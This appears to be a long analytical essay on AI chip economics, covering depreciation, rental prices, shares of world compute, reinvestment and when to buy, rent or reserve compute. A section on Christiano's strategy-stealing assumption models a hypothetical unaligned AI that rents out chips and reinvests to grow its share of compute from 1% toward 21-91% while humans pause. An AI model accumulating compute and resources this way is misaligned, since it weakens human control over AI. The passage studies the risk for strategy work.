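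This result depends on the spot rents of 2023, which contract customers never paid. Suppose the owner had instead rented out the same chip on one-year contracts at the prices SemiAnalysis recorded, starting at $2.98 an hour and renewing at about $2.00, $1.70 and then $2.35 for the last three years. The customer pays for every hour, so the owner nets $22,600, $14,000 and $11,400 in the first three years and $17,100 in each of the last three. The total is almost the same as in Zeoli's example, but much less of it comes early. In a fleet of these chips growing at 50% a year, straight-line depreciation equals 38% of net rent, only two percentage points less than in a fleet that isn't growing.

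If rents had instead fallen to $1.00 from the fourth year onwards, the same growth would raise the margin by 17 points. The effect is large for owners who rent out chips at spot prices in a shortage or whose chips earn little once they are old, and small for owners whose old chips hold their rent. An investor can't tell from the published useful life which case applies. A company's accounts would look much the same in all three cases while it was growing, and would differ only once its growth slowed.

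### What the rents of 2026 settle

Rents in 2026 settle the argument over the useful life of chips bought around 2023. H100s bought then and depreciated over three years would have had a book value of zero in late 2026, when customers were still paying $2.74 an hour to rent them. CoreWeave's contracts will keep its A100s earning revenue until nine years after they entered service, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Both models therefore have economic lives longer than two years.

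For later purchases, the choice of schedule can determine whether the owner reports a profit or a loss. A $40,000 H100 rented out on a one-year contract at $2.00 at the end of 2024, then renewed at $1.70, earned about $25,400 after cash costs in two years. Its owner would report a profit of $12,100 on a six-year schedule, but a loss of $1,300 on a three-year schedule. Rents have risen since then, which helps the owner, but the chip still has to earn well in its fourth, fifth and sixth years to justify the six-year schedule.

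Current rents also cannot show what B200s will earn in 2031. Owners paid far more for them than for H100s, and part of the rent in 2026 was a premium caused by the shortage. Jarc's predicted lifespan was wrong, but the suspicion that investors' money supported demand remains plausible. Rents could therefore fall long before owners have fully depreciated the chips.

### Four values for one chip

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different quantities. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Shivaram Rajgopal, 2026) describes four ways to value a chip. Historical cost is what the owner paid, minus the depreciation charged so far. Value in use is the discounted cash that the chip will help its owner earn. Exit value is what a buyer would pay today, and replacement value is today's cost of buying the same amount of useful work.

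Zeoli's H100 can illustrate all four after three years of service:

| Benchmark | Value in 2026 | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | $20,000 | $40,000 minus three straight-line charges |
| Value in use | $29,800 | Three more years at $12,000, discounted at 10% |
| Exit value | $18,500 to $30,750 | A used H100 alone, or as part of a refurbished server |
| Replacement value | About $33,000 | The share of a $75,000 B200 that matches an H100's peak speed |

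The book value is near the bottom of this range, so the six-year schedule did not overstate what this chip was worth in 2026. The other figures each have a weakness. Value in use depends on the owner's forecast of rents. The price of an H100 sold on its own leaves out the server and network that the $40,000 included. The replacement figure is for a new chip with its full useful life remaining, and peak speed is only a rough measure of useful work.

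Exit value affects the accounts only when an owner has to write equipment down. Under US rules, the owner first adds up the undiscounted cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment. If the total is below book value, the owner reduces the book value to the market price. This H100 passes the test, with $36,000 of expected net rent against a book value of $20,000. If resale value is ignored, it would fail if the expected rent fell below about $1.49 an hour. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so losses on old chips can go unrecorded when new chips in the same group are profitable.

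The group with 10,000 chips would choose its benchmark according to its plans for year five. If it plans to sell the chips, it needs their exit value. If it plans to run them for its own project, value in use is the better measure, even if no outside buyer wants them. Replacement value is what it would cost the group to regain the same computing power after selling. Book value on a six-year schedule would be $5,000 per chip in year five, a figure that depends only on the purchase price and the schedule the group chose on the first day.

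Rajgopal also distinguishes depreciation from the spending a company needs to keep its competitive position, which the investor Warren Buffett discussed in a 1986 letter to shareholders. Investors often use depreciation to estimate this spending, but that doesn't work when technology and prices change quickly. A company whose chips all still work may have to spend more than its depreciation charge to keep up with rivals.

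To see how much an outsider can learn, Rajgopal rebuilt Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it rents no computing power to other companies, which makes its accounts easier to interpret, and because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has. But market prices are less useful for Meta, because it never sells its chips and its ad-ranking systems have no outside market. The right benchmark is therefore value in use, which only Meta can see.

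Rajgopal argues that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that Meta's depreciation is right or that its investment earns more than it costs to fund. In a shorter version for Forbes, he called for a table of the fleet that investors could audit. If Meta listed its chips by model and year of purchase and recorded when it retired them, investors could compare actual service lives with the 5.5 years in its accounts. To judge the investment, they would also need to know how much cash the chips helped to earn.

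## Working out what share of world compute a holding keeps

Rajgopal's four values are all in dollars. If the group with 10,000 chips wants influence over how AI develops, it also needs to know what share of world compute it will own in year five. That share can fall to almost nothing even if every chip still works and rents are rising.

This happened to the first chips in Colossus 1, AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI lists it as the world's largest in September 2024, with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Based on the totals in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), those chips made up about 1.5% of world compute at the end of 2024 and 0.5% a year later. By November 2026, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Over the same period, H100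 rents recovered, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1.

For an owner who buys nothing, the share after t years is

share(t) = starting share × S(t) ÷ gᵗ

Here S(t) is the fraction of the owner's chips that still work, and g is the factor by which world compute grows each year.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s. If the group's chips are H100s, it owned 0.05% of that total. Some of the chips sold had not yet been installed, so the operating total was closer to 16 million if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The group owned 0.06% to 0.08% of the operating total.

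### What the growth estimates count

In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The formula uses the growth rate of total computing power, which converges with the growth rate of sales if sales keep growing at a steady pace. The two rates had not quite converged in 2025, when the total tripled, because sales had grown about sixfold in 2023 and the older stock was small compared with new additions.

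Li measures the total in two ways in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. In the year to mid-2026, the number of 8-bit calculations the chips could do grew 2.6-fold, which is close to You's figure, while the amount of work they could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the second measure also counts memory and communication between chips. Agents hold long conversations in which most of the text repeats from one step to the next. According to SemiAnalysis, a system serving agents has to keep its earlier results in memory and move those results quickly between machines. New chips have improved more at this than at raw calculation, so an H100 falls behind them faster if its owner wants to run agents.

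### A 1% holding over five years

The table applies both estimates, and two slower rates, to an owner who starts with 1% of world compute and buys no more chips. The first three columns of results exclude wear. The last column includes an assumed chip failure rate of 4.2% a year, the average on the Titan supercomputer.

| Yearly growth of world compute (g) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 5 years, with wear |
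|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.22% | 0.010% | 0.0005% | 0.0004% |
| 2.5 | 0.40% | 0.064% | 0.010% | 0.008% |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 0.30% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 1.1 | 0.91% | 0.75% | 0.62% | 0.50% |

At 2.5-fold growth, the owner keeps about a hundredth of the original share. Wear then removes a fifth of what is left, a small loss compared with the 99% already lost to growth. Wear becomes important only when growth is very slow. If world compute grew by 10% a year, wear would account for nearly a third of the yearly rate at which the share shrinks, and at 4.4% growth it would account for half. At the failure rates on the Delta supercomputer, growth would have to fall below 1% a year before wear reduced the share as much as growth did.

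### Keeping share by reinvesting

An owner can try to keep up by spending the chips' net rent on new ones. Let V be the fleet's replacement value today. To keep its share for a year, the fleet has to grow from 1 to g, so the owner must add g − 1 times its present computing power. Let q now stand for the factor by which chips' performance per dollar improves in a year. By the end of the year, each unit of computing power costs 1/q of what it did at the start. The owner can therefore keep its share without borrowing if

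yearly net rent ≥ (g − 1) ÷ q × V

With g at 2.5 and an illustrative q of 1.4, net rent has to reach 107% of replacement value. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. Using that figure for q lowers the requirement to 101%. Replacing worn-out chips at Titan's failure rate would add about three percentage points.

Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The owner would need 150% of replacement value in a flat year and 75% in a year when performance per dollar doubled.

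Buying chips throughout the year helps a little, because the new ones start earning sooner. If the owner bought chips continuously and they started running immediately, the owner would need net rent at an annual rate of 92% (the natural logarithm of g) of the fleet's current replacement value. In practice, installation takes time. CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

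For agents, both g and q change. If g is 4.6, q should also measure agent work per dollar, which has probably improved by more than 1.49-fold. Multiplying q by the ratio between Li's two growth rates gives about 2.6, and a requirement of roughly 137%. This rough guess suggests that keeping a share of the world's capacity to run agents is harder than keeping a share of its raw computing capacity.

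### Whether chips pay for themselves in a year

To meet the 101% requirement, a new chip has to earn back its price within a year. CFi.CN's estimate of nine months, which implies net rent of 133% a year, would be fast enough, but it seems to leave out part of the cost. At Ornn's December rent of $8.92 an hour, a B200 rented around the clock earns about $73,000 a year after cash costs. That repays the $45,000 to $50,000 price of the GPU alone in seven or eight months. With its share of the server, a B200 costs $75,000, which takes just over a year to repay.

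The next table compares chips at late-2026 rents. It assumes that customers rent the chips every hour, that the owner spends all the net rent on new chips at the end of the year, and that no chips fail. An H100's replacement value is again about $33,000.

| Holding | Yearly net rent, as a share of replacement value | Share of world compute kept after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any chip, switched off | 0% | 40% |
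| H100 at $2.74 an hour | 62% | 77% |
| B200 at SemiAnalysis's $6.62 | 71% | 82% |
| B200 at Ornn's $8.92 | 98% | 98% |

Only a B200 at Ornn's spot rent comes close to earning enough to keep its share of world compute, and only if it is never idle. If customers rented it 70% of the time, net rent would fall to 66% of replacement value. Zeoli's H100 from 2023, at the height of an earlier shortage, earned 81% of its purchase price in its first year. That fell even further short, because performance per dollar was barely improving and world capacity, by an older Epoch AI estimate, was growing about 3.3-fold a year.

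Anthropic's deal for Colossus may have done better. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, now equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Assuming the same replacement value and cash costs, those payments would meet the 101% requirement if the part of Colossus 2 is equivalent to fewer than about 110,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what xAI planned for the site. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. One-year payback is therefore possible in a shortage for an owner with a huge block of chips ready to use, but a group with 10,000 chips can't safely assume it.

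The largest owners can spend profits from their software, advertising and retail businesses as well as income from their chips. Even so, in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would need outside money.

Selling stakes in its fleet would help the group keep its share of world compute only if investors valued the fleet above replacement cost. With 10,000 H100s, the group would need about $332 million to keep its share for a year and would have $205 million in net rent. After it spent the $332 million, its fleet would have a replacement value of about $553 million. If investors supplied the missing $127 million at that valuation, they would own 23% of the fleet. The group would keep 77% of its original share, the same as if it had raised nothing.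 A loan would leave the group as sole owner, but it would have to repay the lender from later rents.

### The cost of a year's pause

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption can be tested on the same figures. Suppose an unaligned AI also controls 10,000 H100s, rents them out at $2.74 and spends all the net rent on new chips. After a year it has 1.93 times its original computing power. If the group copies it exactly, the copying works in the sense that the group does as well as the AI, although each has lost 23% of its share of world compute to other buyers.

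If the group instead switches its chips off for a year while it deliberates, it ends the year with 52% as much computing power as the AI. Returning to its original share of world compute would cost $332 million. Of this, $205 million is rent the group gave up by pausing, and it would have needed the other $127 million even without the pause. Because the gap compounds, returning to the original share would cost about $1.5 billion after a three-year pause and $4.3 billion after a five-year pause. The five-year figure is 13 times what it would cost to replace the fleet at the start.

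In Christiano's example, humans hold 99% of resources and the AI holds 1%. If all those resources were compute, and humans bought nothing for five years while the AI reinvested at the H100's rate, the AI would end up with 21%. If it quadrupled its computing power every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, it would end up with 91%. No single buyer could keep quadrupling for long at that scale, because the chip industry would run short of capacity. But even at the slower rate, the humans' share would fall from 99% to 79% because they stopped buying.

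The group can keep buying chips while its members argue about their aims if it gives a manager standing instructions to rent out the chips and reinvest the income. The pause becomes expensive when members can't agree on those instructions or some object to the customers. A tenant decides what the chips do until the lease ends, so the group would keep its claim on later influence while someone else used the compute now. If the unaligned AI offered the highest rent, leasing to it would give the group's competitor more compute.

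A holding's share of world compute is diluted only by other people's purchases. If every buyer paused, nobody would lose any share, but a group that paused alone would be diluted by the full amount that everyone else bought.

Copying is also harder when the rival has advantages the group lacks. OpenAI could quadruple its compute because investors and customers gave it the money. A group that can't yet say what its compute is for may struggle to raise funds on similar terms. An AI that could earn more than the market rent from each chip would pull ahead even if the group reinvested every dollar.

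### Chips as a measure of influence

All these calculations use an owner's share of chips as a crude measure of influence. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but outside estimates from the middle of that year suggested that about half of the compute Meta used went to recommending posts and advertisements. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute for its own research and products, and rented most of it from other companies. If influence comes from deciding what AI systems do, renting compute gives a company more influence than owning it and leasing it out, at least until the contract ends.

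An owner's influence also depends on which models it can run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Two owners with identical fleets could therefore have very different workforces. A group with 10,000 chips but no access to the best models has less influence than its share of compute suggests.

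This makes a chip count unreliable for comparing different owners at one date. It is more reliable for tracking one owner over time, because a better model would usually run on rivals' larger fleets too. An old fleet declines faster by Li's measure, which is closer to the useful work chips can do.

### When absolute capability is enough

For a goal such as medical research, the group doesn't need to keep its share of world compute, and the useful work its chips can do is growing quickly. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI estimates that this price falls by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

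Chips improve 1.49-fold a year, which explains only a small part of even a 9-fold fall in price. Thinner profit margins may explain some of the rest, but much of the fall must come from better software and models, which old chips can often run. So a fleet whose share of world compute drops by 99% could still do far more work in year five than it does today, as long as the group is content with today's quality.

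That condition doesn't hold for any purpose that depends on what others can do. A group that wants to outbid rivals, defend computers against their attacks or win a public argument needs AI nearly as capable as the best available at the time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. In that case, an owner could earn more from renting out compute and still be less able to afford the best AI.

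### If growth slows

World compute can't grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI also argued, using spending figures from mid-2025, that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. It estimated that these delays would push the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

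There is little sign of the slowdown so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

Even if spending on chips stopped growing, an idle owner's share of world compute would still shrink quickly. Suppose total spending stayed level for five years while performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year. With world compute growing 2.5-fold a year until then, 60% of it is less than a year old, so even level spending would add a great deal to the total. World compute would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and a little over 1.5-fold in the fifth. After five years, a 1% holding would have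 shrunk to 0.08%.

The 1.5 row of the share table is therefore roughly what to expect once spending stops growing. Growth would slow to 10% a year only if spending fell sharply or chips stopped improving much. A crash in AI investment could slow growth that much. The idle owner would then keep most of its share, but rents and resale prices would probably collapse too.

A slowdown is more clearly good for an owner who reinvests. At g of 1.5 and q of 1.49, net rent has to reach only 34% of replacement value to maintain the owner's share. The H100's 62% would increase that share if rents held up.

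### Access to new chips

Reinvestment also assumes that the owner can turn money into working chips. Epoch AI estimates that a company usually waits almost no time if it rents less than $30 million of compute, about half a year if it buys between $30 million and $1 billion of chips, and one to two years if it needs a new data centre. With $205 million of rent to reinvest, the group would wait about half a year. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by 58% during that wait.

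The five largest data-centre owners increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, although many of those owners were buying chips throughout. Some of the growth in world compute comes from chips that large companies order for themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. These chips add to g even if a small owner can't buy any of them.

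Location can be another obstacle. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. A group based elsewhere might have to keep its new chips in an American data centre, where it would depend on American law and on a landlord renewing its lease.

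## Choosing whether to use compute now, rent it out or buy later

Some organizations don't need to keep up with the growth of world compute. A public health agency might plan to screen a fixed list of drug compounds in three years, or a safety research group might need a block of chips for one large set of tests. Such an organization can buy chips and leave them idle, buy them and rent them out until the work starts, keep the money and buy later, or do the work now.

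### $40,000 in 2023

Suppose the owner had $40,000 in the second half of 2023 and wanted the computing power in late 2026. The money would have bought one H100 with its share of a server and network. Renting it out on one-year contracts at the prices SemiAnalysis recorded would have earned $48,000 after cash costs over three years, or about $51,000 with interest at an assumed 5%. In 2026, an H100 in a refurbished server sold for $30,750. The table shows the value each choice would have left the owner, in dollars and in GPU-hours at the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour.

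| Choice in 2023 | What the owner has in late 2026 | Value | H100 hours at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and leave idle | An unused H100 | $30,800 | 11,200 |
| Buy and rent out | A used H100 and $51,000 | $81,800 | 29,800 |
| Keep the money | Cash with interest | $46,300 | 16,900 |
| Do the work now | A used H100, less $11,000 in running costs | $19,700 | 7,200, plus 26,300 already used |

Leaving the chip idle gave the worst result. Even if the owner had sold it for the price of a new H100, about $40,600, they would have ended up with less than someone who kept the cash.

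Using the chip straight away gave the most hours, about 33,500 in total. The owner who rented the chip out sold its hours at an average of $2.23 each and then had to buy hours back at $2.74. At the higher spot rents in Zeoli's example, renting it out would have left almost $100,000, enough for 36,500 hours.

The first three choices can be compared over any period. Let P be the chip's price at the start and P′ its price at the end. Let y be the net rent, w the value lost to extra wear and r the interest rate. The owner ends up with:

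- P′ after leaving the chip idle
- P′ + y − w after renting it out
- P × (1 + r) after keeping the money

Renting out a chip beats leaving it idle whenever the net rent, y, exceeds the wear, w. The owner doesn't need to forecast the chip's future price, because it appears in both results. If a working chip fails at Titan's average rate of 4.2% a year and an idle one never fails, wear on a $40,000 H100 costs about $1,700 a year, or 19 cents an hour. With cash costs of $0.40 an hour, idling would be better only if the rent fell below about $0.59 an hour. If wear is negligible, renting out is better at any positive net rent.

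Buying a chip to rent out beats keeping the money if the net rent covers wear, lost interest and the fall in the chip's price. Suppose a B200 costs $75,000 now and will sell for $15,000 in three years. Ignoring wear, it has to earn an average of about $3.30 an hour to cover the lost interest and the fall in price. If the rent started at $6.62 an hour and halved every year, it would average $3.86, so the purchase would pay only if customers rented the chip at least 85% of the time.

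Idling beats keeping the money only when chip prices rise faster than interest accumulates.

### Waiting through 2026

Until late 2025, anyone who planned to rent compute could get much more for their money by waiting. On one-year contracts, $40,000 bought 13,400 H100 hours in the second half of 2023. The same money plus interest bought almost 26,000 hours in October 2025.

In 2026, buyers who waited got fewer hours of compute for their money. At January's contract price of $1.78 an hour, $40,000 bought 22,500 hours. By April it bought 16,900, and at October's price of $2.74 it bought 15,100, though the October price comes from a different index.

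The estimated cost of waiting to rent a B200 depends heavily on which price index is used. Tunguz reports that Ornn's spot price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $8.92 by December, so a customer who waited could afford 4,700 hours instead of 17,300. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports a much smaller increase of 10% to 20% since January, which would have reduced the customer's hours by only about a tenth. Tunguz also finds that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, so customers had some warning of contract price increases.

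Someone who needs chip hours in 2029 would have to buy the chip, because a one-year contract signed in January 2026 would have ended by then. If the price of an H100 stayed at $40,000 throughout 2026, a buyer who waited until January 2027 would earn $2,000 in interest but miss out on $12,100 in net rent.

### Reasons to keep chips idle

The most common reason to hold a reserve is to guarantee access to compute, and the shortage showed how valuable that can be. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s on Amazon's cloud. Other customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that some companies paid more than the current rate to secure chips for later.

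But a reserve is expensive. The chips have to be installed in a powered building, because an owner who keeps them in a warehouse may not find powered space during a shortage. At $2.74 an hour, an installed but idle H100 costs its owner about $23,700 a year in lost rent and colocation fees. If the owner has a 5% chance each year of needing the chip immediately, having it ready must be worth more than $470,000 on that occasion to justify the expense. Few jobs are worth that much per chip. An owner could instead rent the chip out with the right to reclaim it at short notice, as Azure does with its spot hours.

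Fear of a supply cutoff, such as an export ban, is a good reason to buy chips early, but usually not a reason to leave them idle. An owner who rents out chips still owns them when new supplies stop. But the owner may not be able to get them back when needed if the tenant's contract has months left, or if the tenant is in another country and a court or government there blocks their return. Spare parts are an exception and are worth keeping in storage, as Oak Ridge learned when it ran out of replacement cards for its Titan supercomputer.

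An owner may also leave chips idle to hide how much compute it has. Uninstalled chips draw no power and have no customers who might talk about them, although the seller still knows about the purchase. For security, an owner may not want strangers running software on machines it will later use for sensitive work. Both reasons could justify idling, but the owner loses about $20,500 a year in net rent for each warehoused H100.

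### When a delay finishes the job sooner

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) shows when a researcher should postpone buying a computer. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today, and the speed available for a given price doubles every D months. A researcher who waits s months gets a machine that is 2^(s/D) times as fast. The job then finishes after

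T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

The first term is the wait and the second is the running time. Postponing the start by a month adds one month to the first term. If the researcher has not yet waited at all, it also cuts the running time by about N × ln 2 ÷ D months. Waiting therefore helps only if that saving is more than one month:

N > D ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 D

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, as in Moore's law, a job that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes soonest if it starts at once. For a longer job, the best delay is 1.44 D × ln(N ÷ 1.44 D), where D is the doubling time and N is the job's length on today's machine, both in months. After that delay, the run always takes 1.44 D months. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months if started now. A researcher who waits a year, buys a new machine and runs the job for 26 months finishes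 just over three months earlier.

AI chips have recently improved more slowly than that. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49-fold a year, performance per dollar doubles every 21 months, and waiting leads to an earlier finish only for jobs that would take more than 30 months on today's chips. An owner with a three-year job would finish soonest by waiting about five months, but would save only two weeks. That is a small gain for the risk that chip prices rise in the meantime. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the argument for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

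### Training runs and rising prices

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI developers. They assumed a fixed deadline and asked when a developer should buy chips to get the most computing done by then. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a developer who buys at time S and has to finish by time T gets an amount proportional to

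e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later gives better chips but less time to use them. The total is greatest when T − S = 1/g, the same length as Gottbrath and colleagues' threshold.

Based on the 2022 hardware trend alone, the longest worthwhile training run was about 3.6 years. When Sevilla and colleagues added improvements in algorithms, this limit fell to 1.2 years, because a developer who starts early is stuck with an old training method as well as old chips. Epoch AI later updated the figures, with algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gave a limit of 8.6 months. The group expected the longest actual runs to reach that limit around May 2027.

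Much of this advantage from waiting disappears if the owner can change methods after starting. The next table applies the formula to a three-year deadline, assuming hardware improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. One unit is the work a chip bought today would do in a year with today's methods.

| Plan | Method fixed at the start | Methods updated throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now and run for three years | 3 | 24 |
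| Wait for the best date, then buy | 22 (after 28 months) | 37 (after 22 months) |

An owner who starts now and keeps updating their methods does slightly more work than one who waits 28 months and then sticks with a single method. If hardware stopped improving, an owner who updated their methods would gain nothing by waiting to buy.

Rising prices violate the model's central assumption that performance per dollar always improves. When performance per dollar falls, g is negative, and each month of waiting leaves the developer with less computing power and less time to use it. The best choice is then to start immediately, however large the job.

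The model also assumes that chips are worthless once the run ends. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a test of the model on data from 95 training runs, notes that a developer can reuse the chips or rent them out. Higher rents make the years after the run more valuable, which is another reason to buy early. The study also notes that new chips come out only every one or two years, so most runs finish before better hardware is available. The average run used a GPU that was about two and a half years out of date and gave roughly half the best available performance per dollar. Developers evidently weren't timing their purchases as the model assumes, although almost all the runs were within the model's limits.

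Customers who rent can avoid the trade-off between waiting and running time, because a thousand chips can do in one day the work that one chip does in a thousand days. Sevilla and colleagues expected renters to wait until just before the deadline and then rent many chips briefly. That plan works well when rents are falling and chips are easy to find, but in the spring of 2026 rents were not falling and chips were hard to find.

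### Better algorithms on old chips

An H100 can do far more useful work today than in 2023, because developers have found ways to get the same result with fewer calculations. Some design changes particularly help old chips, such as sparse models, which use only a small part of themselves to produce each token. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that with Llama 2 70B, an older dense model, a fully used A100 costs $0.28 per million output tokens and an H100 costs $0.26. With a newer sparse model, it estimates $0.12 for the A100 and $0.27 for the H100. The sparse model was tested with different software setups on the two chips, so the size of the A100's cost advantage is uncertain.

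Several estimates put this progress at about threefold a year. Epoch AI's range for training is twofold to sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range. For running finished models, *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three such figures, with halving times of six to eight months, but argues that their close agreement is misleading because the explanations behind them are quite different.

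The true rate of algorithmic progress could be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold a year or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, which depends partly on the weights its author chose for different levels of capability. Over three years, twofold annual progress would multiply a chip's useful work by 8, threefold by 27, and sixtyfold by 216,000.

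Even the threefold rate of progress changes the earlier comparisons. A customer who waited from January to October 2026 got a third fewer H100 hours, but each hour could do about 2.3 times as much, so waiting still yielded about 50% more useful work. In the 2023 example, the owner who rented out the chip and worked in late 2026 would have done about twice as much useful work as the one who started immediately. The customer who waited for a B200 at Ornn's spot price would still have lost about 40%, even with this progress.

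These gains are for language models, so an agency that runs flood simulations can't expect its software to become three times as efficient every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress in training depends on scale. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from a new type of neural network, the transformer, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow, so an owner who trains small models would have gained less than average. An owner who runs models that others have trained can still benefit if the developers release them.

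Better algorithms are also a weak reason to hold chips instead of cash, since someone who rents chips in three years will have the same algorithms. The chip's owner has an advantage only if the extra output per chip raises rents, as Patel argued it had for the H100, because the cash holder then has to pay more for each hour.

A method that triples the work every chip can do also helps rivals, so an owner's share of world compute stays the same. That doesn't matter to the drug-screening agency. But a group that wants to test AI systems as fast as companies build them doesn't get this benefit from waiting, because the companies can use the same methods on far more chips.

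### Early results or better researchers

Research can be more useful when it is done earlier, which the comparison so far has not taken into account. Results often build on one another. An early experiment can show that a method doesn't work, suggest a better question and give researchers experience they can pass on to new colleagues. Some results also lose their value if they come late. If a safety group finds a dangerous flaw in a model three years after its release, it can't protect the people who used the model during those years.

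One reason to wait is that future AI systems may be able to do much more of the research. Compute could then be used to run AI researchers as well as experiments, which would help a group that has money for chips but few staff. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points to research contributions from systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for discovering algorithms. But it finds the size of these contributions hard to compare with human effort, partly because people mostly report successes. Faster progress in AI capabilities would be stronger evidence, but it shows up only after developers have built the better models, so an owner who waits for it will learn late whether waiting was worthwhile.

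Safety researchers have a particular reason not to wait too long to use their compute. The AI systems they hope will do research for them later may be the same systems they need to test, in which case they would have to trust the systems' work before knowing whether that was safe.

An owner can also split its budget. If it spends a tenth on early work and the results have no value of their own, that work must make the remaining nine-tenths at least 11% more productive to break even. A safety group could easily gain that much by learning which tests are worth running on a large scale. The drug-screening agency already has its list and method, so it would probably learn less, but a small trial could still reveal a mistake in the setup before it spent the rest of the money.

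## Choosing how to hold a claim on later compute

An organisation that wants computing time in a few years can pay now for a promise of compute, or buy something that will make compute easier to get then, instead of owning chips in the meantime.

| Claim | What it delivers | Newer hardware | If the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Hours on a particular type of chip | Usually stays with that chip | Holder loses the hours and may recover part of the price |
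| Prepaid dollar credit | Whatever the provider sells, at that day's price | Follows the provider's range | Holder joins the other creditors |
| Cash-settled future | Money linked to one chip's rent | Stays with that chip's rent | Clearing house stands behind the payment |
| Powered building | Space for chips the owner still has to buy | Accepts new chips, sometimes after a refit | Owner keeps the building |

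### Reservations and credits

Longer reservations cost less per hour. If a megawatt holds about 560 B200s, the contract prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected come to about $8.20 per GPU-hour for terms of three to six months, a little over $4 for three years, and $2.00 to $3.80 for five years.

But these contracts usually start as soon as the chips are running. If the group with 10,000 chips sold them and signed a five-year reservation, the reservation would run out just as its members reached a decision. They would need a contract that starts in year five, or permission to sublet until then. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a paper on pricing reserved compute, describes hyperscalers' reservations as only partly transferable.

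A distant start date also gives the supplier more time to go bankrupt. In simplified form, the paper values a reservation as

value = S × G + (1 − S) × R × V − L

Here S is the chance that the supplier survives until delivery, and G is what the hours will be worth if they arrive, discounted to today. V is the price the customer paid, R is the share of that price the customer recovers if the supplier fails, and L is the expected loss from outages. Suppose a customer pays $20,000 for a year of H100 time that starts in three years, and G is also $20,000. If the supplier has an 85% chance of surviving and the customer would recover 30% of the price after a failure, the claim is worth $17,900 before subtracting expected outage losses.

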